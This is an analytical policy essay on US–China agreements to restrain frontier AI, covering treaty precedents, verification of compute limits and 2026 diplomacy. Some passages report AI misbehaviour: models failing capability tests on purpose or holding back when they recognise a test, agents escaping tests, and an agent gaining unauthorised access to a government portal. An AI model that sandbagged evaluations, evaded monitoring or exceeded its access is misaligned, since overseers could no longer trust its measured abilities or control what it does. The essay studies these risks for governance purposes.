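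Both positions matter for AI, where China is also behind. A country that refuses to agree to stay behind in warheads will probably refuse to do so in chips. If a third country approached the frontier in AI, an agreement between Washington and Beijing could fail in the same way.

### Giving up a profitable product

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 shows that governments can restrain a profitable industry, though it did not require any state to give up military power. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's supply and spent years disputing the evidence. In 1986 it began supporting international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop producing CFCs.

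Cutting CFCs was easier than restraining AI for several reasons. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, so the danger was no longer just a prediction. DuPont could hope to sell substitutes. American officials also estimated that the health benefits of cutting CFCs would outweigh the costs for the United States even if few other countries made cuts, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

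The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required countries to halve their CFC use over about a decade. In 1990, governments agreed to a full phase-out and created a fund to pay poorer countries' costs. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the agreement, which gave those countries a reason to join, and eventually every country did.

Anyone can check compliance with the CFC ban by measuring the air, which exposes no secrets. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and the next year they traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell quickly. Coe and Vaynman's theory is about weapons, but it would predict this result when outsiders can detect cheating on their own.

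### Which cases AI resembles

| Case | Military value | Commercial value | States that mattered | Visible from outside | Disaster or clear warning first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships (1922) | High | Low | 5 | Yes | First World War | Held until 1936 |
| Atomic bombs (1946) | Very high | Uncertain | 2 | No | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | No deal |
| Spread of the bomb (1968) | Very high | Some, in nuclear power | Dozens | Partly | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Mostly held |
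| Biological weapons (1972) | Doubtful | High for related research | 2 at first | No | No | Soviet Union cheated |
| Missile defence (1972) | Uncertain | None | 2 | Yes | Cuban missile crisis | Held until 2002 |
| Intermediate-range missiles (1987) | Moderate | None | 2 | Partly | No | Held until 2019 |
| CFCs (1987) | None | High | Dozens | Yes | Ozone hole | Mostly held |
| Frontier AI | Probably very high | Very high | 2, plus suppliers | Data centres, but not what they run | No | – |

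AI has the military value of nuclear weapons and far more commercial value than CFCs had. None of the earlier successes involved a technology with both kinds of value. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the dilemma of states that would like to curb an expensive military competition but don't want to lose the civilian benefits. Governments faced the same problem with aircraft in the 1920s and failed to solve it.

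In other respects AI looks more promising. Only two states have to agree at first, as with missiles, and the largest data centres are as hard to hide as battleships. Their computations are much easier to hide. Inspectors would need a way to check them without learning a company's or an army's secrets, and whether that is possible is largely a technical question. The factory sensor in the INF Treaty suggests that such problems can sometimes be solved.

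AI has caused no disaster on the scale of Hiroshima, and history doesn't clearly support the common assumption that governments will act only after one. The discovery of the ozone hole helped bring about limits on the chemicals that caused it, but the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki didn't lead governments to adopt the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that the Cold War's false alarms made governments much more willing to limit weapons. A disaster may convince leaders that a technology is dangerous, but also that they must have it before their rivals do.

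Lists of precedents tend to make arms control look easier than it is, because failed negotiations usually leave no treaty to cite. The draft treaty against superintelligence cites a precedent for nearly every clause, but other agreements with similar clauses failed or never came about. In 1899 several great powers promised not to use shells designed to spread poison gas, but both sides used gas on a huge scale in the First World War. Some apparent successes also involved weapons that states had little interest in. The lists are biased in the other direction too, because they miss arms races that never started, which left no treaty and gave historians little reason to write about them.

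### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

Sceptics have good reasons to distrust comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons. A bomb has one use and a country that goes without it loses very little trade, but going without better AI may mean losing medicines, income and tools to defend the country's networks. Governments owned the bombs they negotiated over, whereas frontier AI is built by private companies that answer to investors. In 1946 everyone knew what an atomic bomb did to a city, but experts still disagree about whether superintelligence would escape control, which makes negotiation harder because one side may not believe in the danger.

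The biggest difference is that the superpowers limited their nuclear weapons after each had built thousands, and every treaty left each with enough to destroy the other. This made cheating less dangerous, because a few hidden missiles would have changed little. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. A ban on superintelligence is a limit of zero, so the Cold War treaties lend more support to caps on AI that both countries already have than to a promise never to build the next kind.

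But the analogy can also make restraint look harder than it is. American leaders did not fear that their own missiles would choose to attack Americans, whereas a badly controlled AI could harm its owner first. In that respect AI is closer to CFCs, which damaged the ozone layer over the countries that made them, or to biological weapons, which might infect the army using them.

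## Whether compliance can be checked

American satellites could count Soviet missile silos, but satellite images can't show whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions. To check a limit on AI, an inspector would need to know where the chips are, what they are computing, how capable the resulting models are, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research. Governments can already find most large data centres. The rest is harder to establish, and gets harder as developers learn to do more with fewer chips.

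### Finding the chips

New chips are fairly easy to follow because so few factories make them. An authority could give each chip an identity number and track it from the factory to a declared data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect this to work for some years, because a factory that could make frontier AI chips is too big and complex to build in secret. If a factory refused to cooperate, members could try to stop its production.

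Chips that companies have already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that investigators could trace many of the others but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

A register shows where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. A server sends the chip a puzzle that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't speed it up. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of twenty methods, cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could run these checks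 for less than $1 million over several years. Nvidia's H100 already has suitable security hardware. The check detects a move out of Southeast Asia more reliably than a move across a nearby border.

Cruder methods may also work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) discusses video inspections of data centres and short-notice demands that an owner return a particular chip, which will be hard for anyone who has smuggled it abroad. It also suggests treating export enforcement as a trial run for later agreements. The Chip Security Act could provide that trial run if Congress passes it.

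How easily an undeclared data centre can be found depends mainly on its size. One with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and usually needs cooling towers, which look odd on such a small building. In one test, software that examined satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

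Those results assume the owner isn't hiding anything. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten say nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the larger ones would be hard to hide. Their evidence comes from public sources, so intelligence agencies may do better.

### Seeing what the chips compute

An inspector who visits a data centre can count the chips and make sure that idle ones stay switched off, but a visit alone won't show what the other chips are doing. Training a model and running one produce different patterns of power use and network traffic, and software has identified AI training from these patterns with 95% accuracy. But the owners in those tests weren't trying to fool the software. Even if the accuracy held up when owners did, a 5% error rate would mean about 50 false alarms for every 1,000 legal jobs.

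A more convincing method is to repeat part of the training. While training a model, the developer regularly saves a copy of its weights and gives the inspector a "hash" of each copy, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. The inspector later picks a random stretch of the training, reruns it with the declared code and data, and checks that the result matches the next saved copy. This can show that a declared training run was genuine but not that it was the only one, so the inspector also has to account for the rest of the chips' time.

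Recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre could help inspectors check compliance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to check the records against what the developer declared.

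Ideally, each chip would count its own operations and report them. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure versions would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

| Method | What it could establish | Ansari's rating, April 2026 | Main weakness |
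|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who should have each chip | Near-term | Incomplete for chips already sold |
| Location check | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term | Useless if the owner disconnects the chip |
| Power monitoring | That a large cluster is running | Usable now, coarsely | Can't tell AI from other heavy computing |
| On-site inspection | What equipment a declared site has | Usable now | Takes many people and isn't continuous |
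| Workload classification | Whether a job is AI training | Usable now if owners cooperate | Unproven against disguise |
| Rerunning parts of training | Whether a declared run is genuine | Needs research | Misses undeclared runs |
| Secure counters on chips | How much a chip has computed | Needs research | Years from wide use |

Ansari points out that the verification methods a treaty most needs are the least mature. Governments could sign a treaty before those methods were ready, but inspectors would then have to be stationed inside the data centres or keep many of the chips switched off.

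### Looking for forbidden research

A new training method can be a few lines of code or an idea in somebody's head. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, asks how governments could check that nobody is doing research that an agreement prohibits. Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's draft treaty, leaves open which research that should be. The June 2026 paper compares 28 methods in four groups:

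- **Finding secret projects (8 methods):** whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants and sting operations, among others.
- **Monitoring known organisations (12):** for example, resident auditors, AI tools that review code, and advance registration of research plans.
- **Checking declared chips (5):** inspectors review training runs and data, or look for banned research in what people ask AI models to do.
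- **Keeping knowledge and tools from spreading (3):** chiefly by restricting models that could do the research themselves.

Research often needs little computing power. According to Scher, Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that about half of the innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

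Many ideas that work on eight chips fail on thousands, so someone who made a discovery in secret would want to test it on a large cluster. Most large clusters would be under inspection, and Scher proposes checking every training run on them for unfamiliar methods. This wouldn't stop a government that had a large secret data centre.

Scher concludes that such data centres are the hardest problem. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would probably be best at finding secret projects, Scher finds, and automated checks of code and AI use best for known organisations. Scher also concludes that governments could start interviewing researchers almost immediately, whereas many checks on chips need years of development. The ranking is informal and most of the methods haven't been tried on AI, so it suggests what to develop first but doesn't show that a ban would work. Scher remains uncertain how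 easy verification would be.

Whistleblowers have a good record in finance. An American programme that gives them 10 to 30% of the penalties collected has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. For AI, Scher suggests adding asylum for whistleblowers and their families. But whistleblowing depends on secret projects needing many people. If each person on a project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 87% with 200 people but only 10% with ten. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project can operate with fewer people who might report it.

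Interviews and intelligence have similar limits. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough for spies to watch the most important ones. But a government could also use this surveillance to harass its critics, and Scher warns that several of the methods are open to this kind of abuse.

### Why a fixed limit on compute weakens

A fixed limit on training compute would not last, even with perfect knowledge of the world's chips. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in AI capability. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he also disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some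 that had advanced the frontier.

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, after two years a developer could do with 10²⁴ operations what used to take 3.6 × 10²⁵. Governments would have to cut a limit on operations to a thirty-sixth of its original level within those two years to hold constant what developers can do under it.

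The same arithmetic applies to hidden data centres. At half their theoretical speed, 10,000 H100s would perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months, so a site that might escape detection today could train a model on the scale of most of this year's Claude models. After two years of sixfold annual improvement, about 280 chips, few enough to fit in a few shipping containers, could train an equally capable model in the same time.

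The forum user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Kaplan's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that whether it is bad news depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Kaplan's figure covers most but not all Claude models, and Nesov guesses that the strongest took more. But some proposed limits now look far too high. Koopmanschap and Barten list training ceilings for four proposals, and two of these are 10²⁷, at least ten times what most of this year's Claude models used.

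The sixfold figure may be too high for small projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the past gains it could reconstruct to two changes that help more at large scale, so someone with a few hundred chips may benefit much less. MIRI estimated a higher figure, 16- to 60-fold a year, for matching an existing model in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

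A treaty could also slow the improvement itself. Developers need compute to test their ideas, and Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut the effort spent on it to 1–10% of its present level. That figure is speculative, but some reduction seems likely. If research continued as it does now, a limit on compute alone would work for perhaps a year or two before it needed tightening. That might be enough for the slowdown Amodei wants, but a halt lasting decades would also need controls on research, which are much more intrusive.

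### Measuring capability instead

Governments could limit how capable a model is, regardless of what it took to build. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes using perplexity, which developers already measure. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text. Perplexity and "loss" are two ways of expressing how far off its predictions are, and lower is better. Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels that none will cross until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

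Pretraining loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations doesn't capture. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. A fixed limit on compute would miss much of an acceleration like that if it came from better algorithms.

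But loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results) to teach it to solve problems. Radar Digital cites Kaplan's data, in which Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies into more reinforcement learning, which might make their models less safe.

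A company could also cheat on the measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a capable model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter, so it would look very weak. An auditor would notice that trick, but might miss subtler ones, such as a change in how the model divides text into "tokens", the pieces it predicts. Honest companies already divide text differently. Anthropic splits each word into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its perplexity per token, according to *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove much of that difference.

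Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep inventing better algorithms under the limit without using them, and that the first to break the agreement could then leap ahead. They still support the proposal, partly because delay is useful even if some of it is later lost.

An alternative is to test what finished models can do. Such tests come closest to measuring what governments care about, but they tend to give only a lower bound on a model's abilities, and enforcing a limit requires an upper bound. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish one reliably. A developer could train a model to fail the tests, test it without its best tools, or show inspectors a weaker version. The model might also recognise a test and hold back without being told to. Inspectors could train the model further to bring out hidden skills, if the developer let them.

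Kaplan prefers a mixture of measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new systems is done by AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports on AI's share of research, the oversight of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Such figures depend heavily on definitions. For example, a company could label work on a better model "safety research", or have an employee approve each step of work that AI had really done. Evaluators embedded in the company could check some of these figures.

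A mixture of measures is harder to cheat than a single measure because faking one leaves the others unchanged. An inspector should be suspicious of a model that was trained with 10²⁶ operations and has a very low loss but does badly on every hacking test.

### What inspectors would learn

An inspector with enough access to check a training run could learn methods worth billions of dollars, and one who could copy the weights could take the whole model. Inspecting military sites is riskier because their data might reveal which networks an army plans to attack, and a visit would show where sabotage would do the most damage. Earlier arms control talks often failed over this trade-off between inspection and security.

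Several designs would let inspectors learn only whether a rule has been broken. A hash commits a developer to a file without revealing its contents. Both sides could build a neutral cluster that reruns part of a training run and reports only whether the results match. Scher suggests that an AI could read all of a company's code and report only findings such as "this code implements a novel training algorithm". But the company might trick the AI or hide some of its code.

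Each side also has to trust the equipment. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspicions that its H20 chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, which Nvidia denied. China is unlikely to accept an American chip that reports its location to an American server, let alone one that stops working when the US government withdraws a licence. Measuring power and network traffic from outside the chip avoids part of this problem, because each country could examine the instruments or bring its own.

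The case for openness is stronger for companies than for armies, because a leaked trade secret costs money and automated checks could protect most trade secrets. The two governments might want to exempt military data centres, but an exempt site with 10,000 H100 chips could exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 28 hours. They could instead cap the electricity that each exempt site receives, which an inspector can measure at the fence. One megawatt runs about 1,000 H100s, which would need three years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Neither army would be happy with so little computing power, and nobody has solved this problem.

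### How much cheating an agreement could tolerate

An agreement can survive some cheating if the cheater can't gain a dangerous advantage before the other side finds out and responds. How much cheating is tolerable depends on what the agreement allows. Suppose a slowdown let both countries train models with up to 10²⁷ operations. A secret site with 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to match one legal training run, so failing to detect it would do little harm. If the agreement instead set MIRI's limit, the same site would pass it in little over a day and exceed it a hundredfold in four months, which could make it the most advanced project in the world.

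One such breach wouldn't necessarily destroy humanity, since developers have trained many models with more than 10²⁴ operations and none has done so. But the danger would grow as algorithms improved. On MIRI's premise, the world could tolerate small violations early on but almost none later, when they would be hardest to detect.

The longer a secret project runs, the more likely it is to be discovered. If a government has a 10% chance each month of discovering a project, it has a 34% chance of finding one that lasts four months and a 92% chance of finding one that lasts two years. An agreement is therefore safer if it sets its limit well below the dangerous level, because a cheater would need longer to reach it. A country with a six-month lead can also tolerate a secret project that would gain its rival three months, provided that it can resume its own work quickly.

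Some agreements need hardly any inspection. If the United States and China agreed not to let companies publish the weights of models above a certain level of ability, a violation would be almost impossible to hide, because anyone could download a suspicious model and test it. Governments could check compliance with the methods they have now, while engineers worked on methods for checking a limit on training.

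## What the US and Chinese governments did in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to talk about AI's risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. According to the American account, they also agreed to keep humans in charge of major military action. These commitments fall far short of a joint limit on publishing model weights, which the two governments could adopt without new inspection technology if they wanted to. At home, the White House asked American companies for voluntary safeguards.

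| Step | Does it bind anyone? | Can anyone check it? | What did anyone give up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks | No | Yes, since both sides attend | Some officials' time |
| Channel for AI incidents | Neither side has published a duty to report | Only in part, because a state can't see what its rival leaves out | Nothing so far |
| Human control of military AI | Neither side has published a text | No | Probably nothing |
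| White House Accord | No | Evaluators inside companies could check some of it | Some secrecy, for companies that follow it |

### The dialogue

In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun says that the US and Chinese presidents agreed at their Beijing meeting that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI. American and Chinese officials had discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but they held no second round before President Biden left office.

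The two governments first met for the new dialogue in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the meeting took place during trade talks in the United States. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who lead the trade talks, also led the AI dialogue.

Attaching AI to the trade talks got the dialogue started quickly because trade officials already meet regularly, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China has broken off useful talks over unrelated disputes before. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks and cancelled several military ones because Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, had visited Taiwan.

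After Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September, each government published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and the passages on AI are nearly identical. Each describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. There are two small differences:

- The White House says the next exchange will happen "by November 2026", and the Chinese text says "in November 2026".
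- The White House writes "super intelligence" throughout, and the Chinese text writes "AI".

The second difference matters mainly because the White House also said that both sides agreed to use Trump's term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Beijing's statement did not mention it. An American announcement that China has agreed to something is therefore not very strong evidence that China will act on it.

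It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the official Chinese account of that meeting doesn't mention a new round, and neither government appears to have announced one since.

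An exchange on testing would be worthwhile and wouldn't require either country to slow down. China could benefit, since one of its officials has called for more professional testing. The United States would benefit if Chinese companies tested their models better before publishing the weights.

### The incident channel

Some have compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

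A channel between Washington and Beijing that covered only attacks on each other's systems would have missed two incidents in 2026. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal. Because the victim was Australian and the developer American, Washington might have seen no reason to tell Beijing, although China would have wanted to know whether the same model could get into its networks. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved two companies based in the United States.

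The two governments could borrow from a 1971 agreement that is more precise than the hotline. In it, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and risk nuclear war. They also promised advance notice of certain missile launches. An AI version could cover any system that escapes its developer's control and reaches outside networks, whoever owns them.

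Even a precise rule would depend on governments reporting honestly. A government that reports an escaped agent tells its rival that one of its developers has lost control, and perhaps which weakness the agent exploited. It will be tempted to wait until it has repaired the damage, when a warning is least useful. The rule would also depend on the other government answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and Beijing refused.

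Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that this kind of problem is why Washington and Beijing need to make a habit of talking before they face an emergency. They work at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit that promotes crisis communications. Their advice seems sensible, because officials who have already exchanged several minor reports are more likely to believe an alarming one.

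### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump said he and Xi favoured minimum guardrails but did not define them. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same trip he rejected global rules that he said could hold AI back, so he meant national or bilateral guardrails at most. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, but like Trump he names no limit.

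The most specific news came from Bessent the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him telling CNBC that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said that no major operation should begin without a human involved.

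The first of these versions would rule out a defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles before anyone can react, or a drone that picks its own targets after losing contact with its operator. The others would allow both if a person had approved the operation. A general who spent ten seconds approving a plan written by AI would arguably satisfy every version. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

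China does not appear to have confirmed it. Xinhua's account of the meeting contains only Xi's general line about human control, which he has used since at least July. By contrast, when Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments said so in their published accounts.

Beijing's silence does not amount to a denial, as it may prefer not to publicise a conversation about its armed forces. But this is the second time this year that Washington has announced more than Beijing would affirm on a security question. After the May summit, the White House said the two presidents had confirmed a shared goal of denuclearising North Korea, which Chinese statements did not affirm, according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. Until China comments on Bessent's account, it is better to treat it as one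 participant's description of a conversation.

Even if China confirmed every word, neither army would have to change much. Since 2012, American policy has required that commanders be able to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force, and generals rarely want to let a machine decide to start a war. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the promise was kept, because a weapon that waits for a human's approval looks the same as one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the need for approval.

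The understanding does nothing to slow AI development, but it could still be useful if the two governments wrote it down. An officer under pressure to let AI respond faster could point to it, and each side would have slightly less reason to fear that the other's machines might start a war by mistake. That fear is one route to a worst-case outcome.

### What Washington asked of its own companies

On 29 September the White House published its Accord on Super Intelligence, which endorses industry-wide safeguards similar to those Anthropic had adopted, including outside evaluators. This is a real change for a president who two weeks earlier had called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax. But the Accord is voluntary, so a company can drop any safeguard it finds too slow or expensive.

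An earlier set of promises suggests how this may turn out. In 2023 the Biden White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing models for dangers and protecting their weights. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored sixteen companies on what they had publicly disclosed about keeping these commitments. The companies averaged just over half the available points, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for the security of model weights was only 17%, with eleven companies scoring zero.

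Low disclosure scores don't prove that the companies broke their promises, since a company may protect its weights well and say little about how. But the public could not tell whether they had, which is a serious weakness in a commitment that depends on reputation. Embedded evaluators would help if they could publish their findings. Even a voluntary promise could have legal consequences, because a company that publicly promises a safeguard and then secretly abandons it might face a charge of deceiving consumers.

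On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the *Washington Examiner*. Choosing Clayton makes sense if the main worry is what other countries are building. Intelligence agencies would also have to do much of the work of detecting secret projects under any agreement with China. But the task force would need authority under an existing or new law to have power over American developers.

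Congress has not passed the kind of law Amodei wants, which would let officials block a dangerous model. The AI measures it seemed about to pass in December are the three export control bills, which limit what China can buy rather than what American companies may build. The administration has also tried to weaken the rules that do bind developers. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

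A federal law may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of Congress after winning November's elections. Some of them want more oversight of AI. They would still need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses, so the law's chances depend largely on whether he meant it when he said he didn't mind guardrails.

### First steps or cheap talk

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. The two governments also agreed at the summit to speed up work on military crisis communications. Optimists can point out that arms control also began with small steps. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most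 nuclear tests that August. Their agreement on nuclear accidents came eight months before the first limits on missiles.

Optimists can also cite Bessent's November speech, in which he said the two nations should show how to "reconcile the demands of competition with the responsibilities of leadership". This is about as close as a senior member of Trump's government has come to accepting that leading states have a special duty, and it resembles what Xi said at the White House about capability and responsibility. But in the same speech Bessent warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. After Shenzhen he said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

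Sceptics argue that neither government gave anything up. The US tightened its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and China has not agreed to stop its companies from publishing the weights of dangerous models. Bessent said the rivalry would not affect the military understanding because it had "nothing to do with competition". A sceptic would say that is why the two sides could agree on it.

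The history of the hotline is inconclusive. The test ban followed years of negotiation and would probably have happened without a hotline, and the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until the mid-1980s. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps says both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

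Game theory gives some support to the sceptics. Friendly talks may not be enough even if the two sides lack only trust, because a state that intends to race still benefits when its rival holds back. In the earlier example, the rival's restraint raises the racing state's payoff from 1.2 to 2.8. A state will therefore promise restraint whatever it plans to do, and a sensible rival will discount the promise.

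American officials can still use talks to share convincing evidence that agents escape from tests. This would give China its own reason to hold back, which promises can't do. The September dialogue could work for this if it includes people who understand the evidence, not only trade negotiators.

So far the sceptics have described the two governments' actions more accurately, because a state determined to race could also have taken every step they took together. The optimists may still be right about where those steps lead. It would be more telling if a government acted against its immediate interest, such as by using the channel to report an embarrassing failure that its rival hadn't noticed. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could at least publish a definition of an incident and a shared text on military AI.

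### What the public wants

Voters do not seem to be holding the American government back. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Eighty percent chose keeping the rules and 9% chose faster development. The question combined AI safety with data security, though, so some people may have been thinking more about their personal data than about catastrophes.

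In 2025 the Future of Life Institute asked 2,000 American adults more directly about superhuman AI. The 64% who favoured restraint answered either that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable or that nobody should ever develop it. The Institute campaigns for a ban, and it didn't mention any drawbacks of waiting for proof of safety. Support might well fall if respondents were told that China would carry on or that new medicines would arrive later.

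There is much less evidence of public opinion from China. In April 2023, the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence, which Zeng Yi directs, surveyed 566 people online about the open letter that called for a six-month pause. More than 90% thought that every large model used in public services should have a framework for ethics, safety and governance, but only about 27% supported the pause. We can't infer what the Chinese public thinks now from a small online survey in 2023, though the answers are close to Beijing's position, which favours safety rules but not a slowdown.

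Chinese people are also more optimistic about AI in general. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of respondents in China agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos surveyed roughly a thousand people online in each country, and its Chinese sample is more urban and better educated than the country's population. The question also wasn't about restraint, and someone can like a translation app and still fear superintelligence. Still, an American president who accepted limits on AI would probably have public support, while nothing in these surveys suggests that the Chinese public is pressing Xi to slow down.
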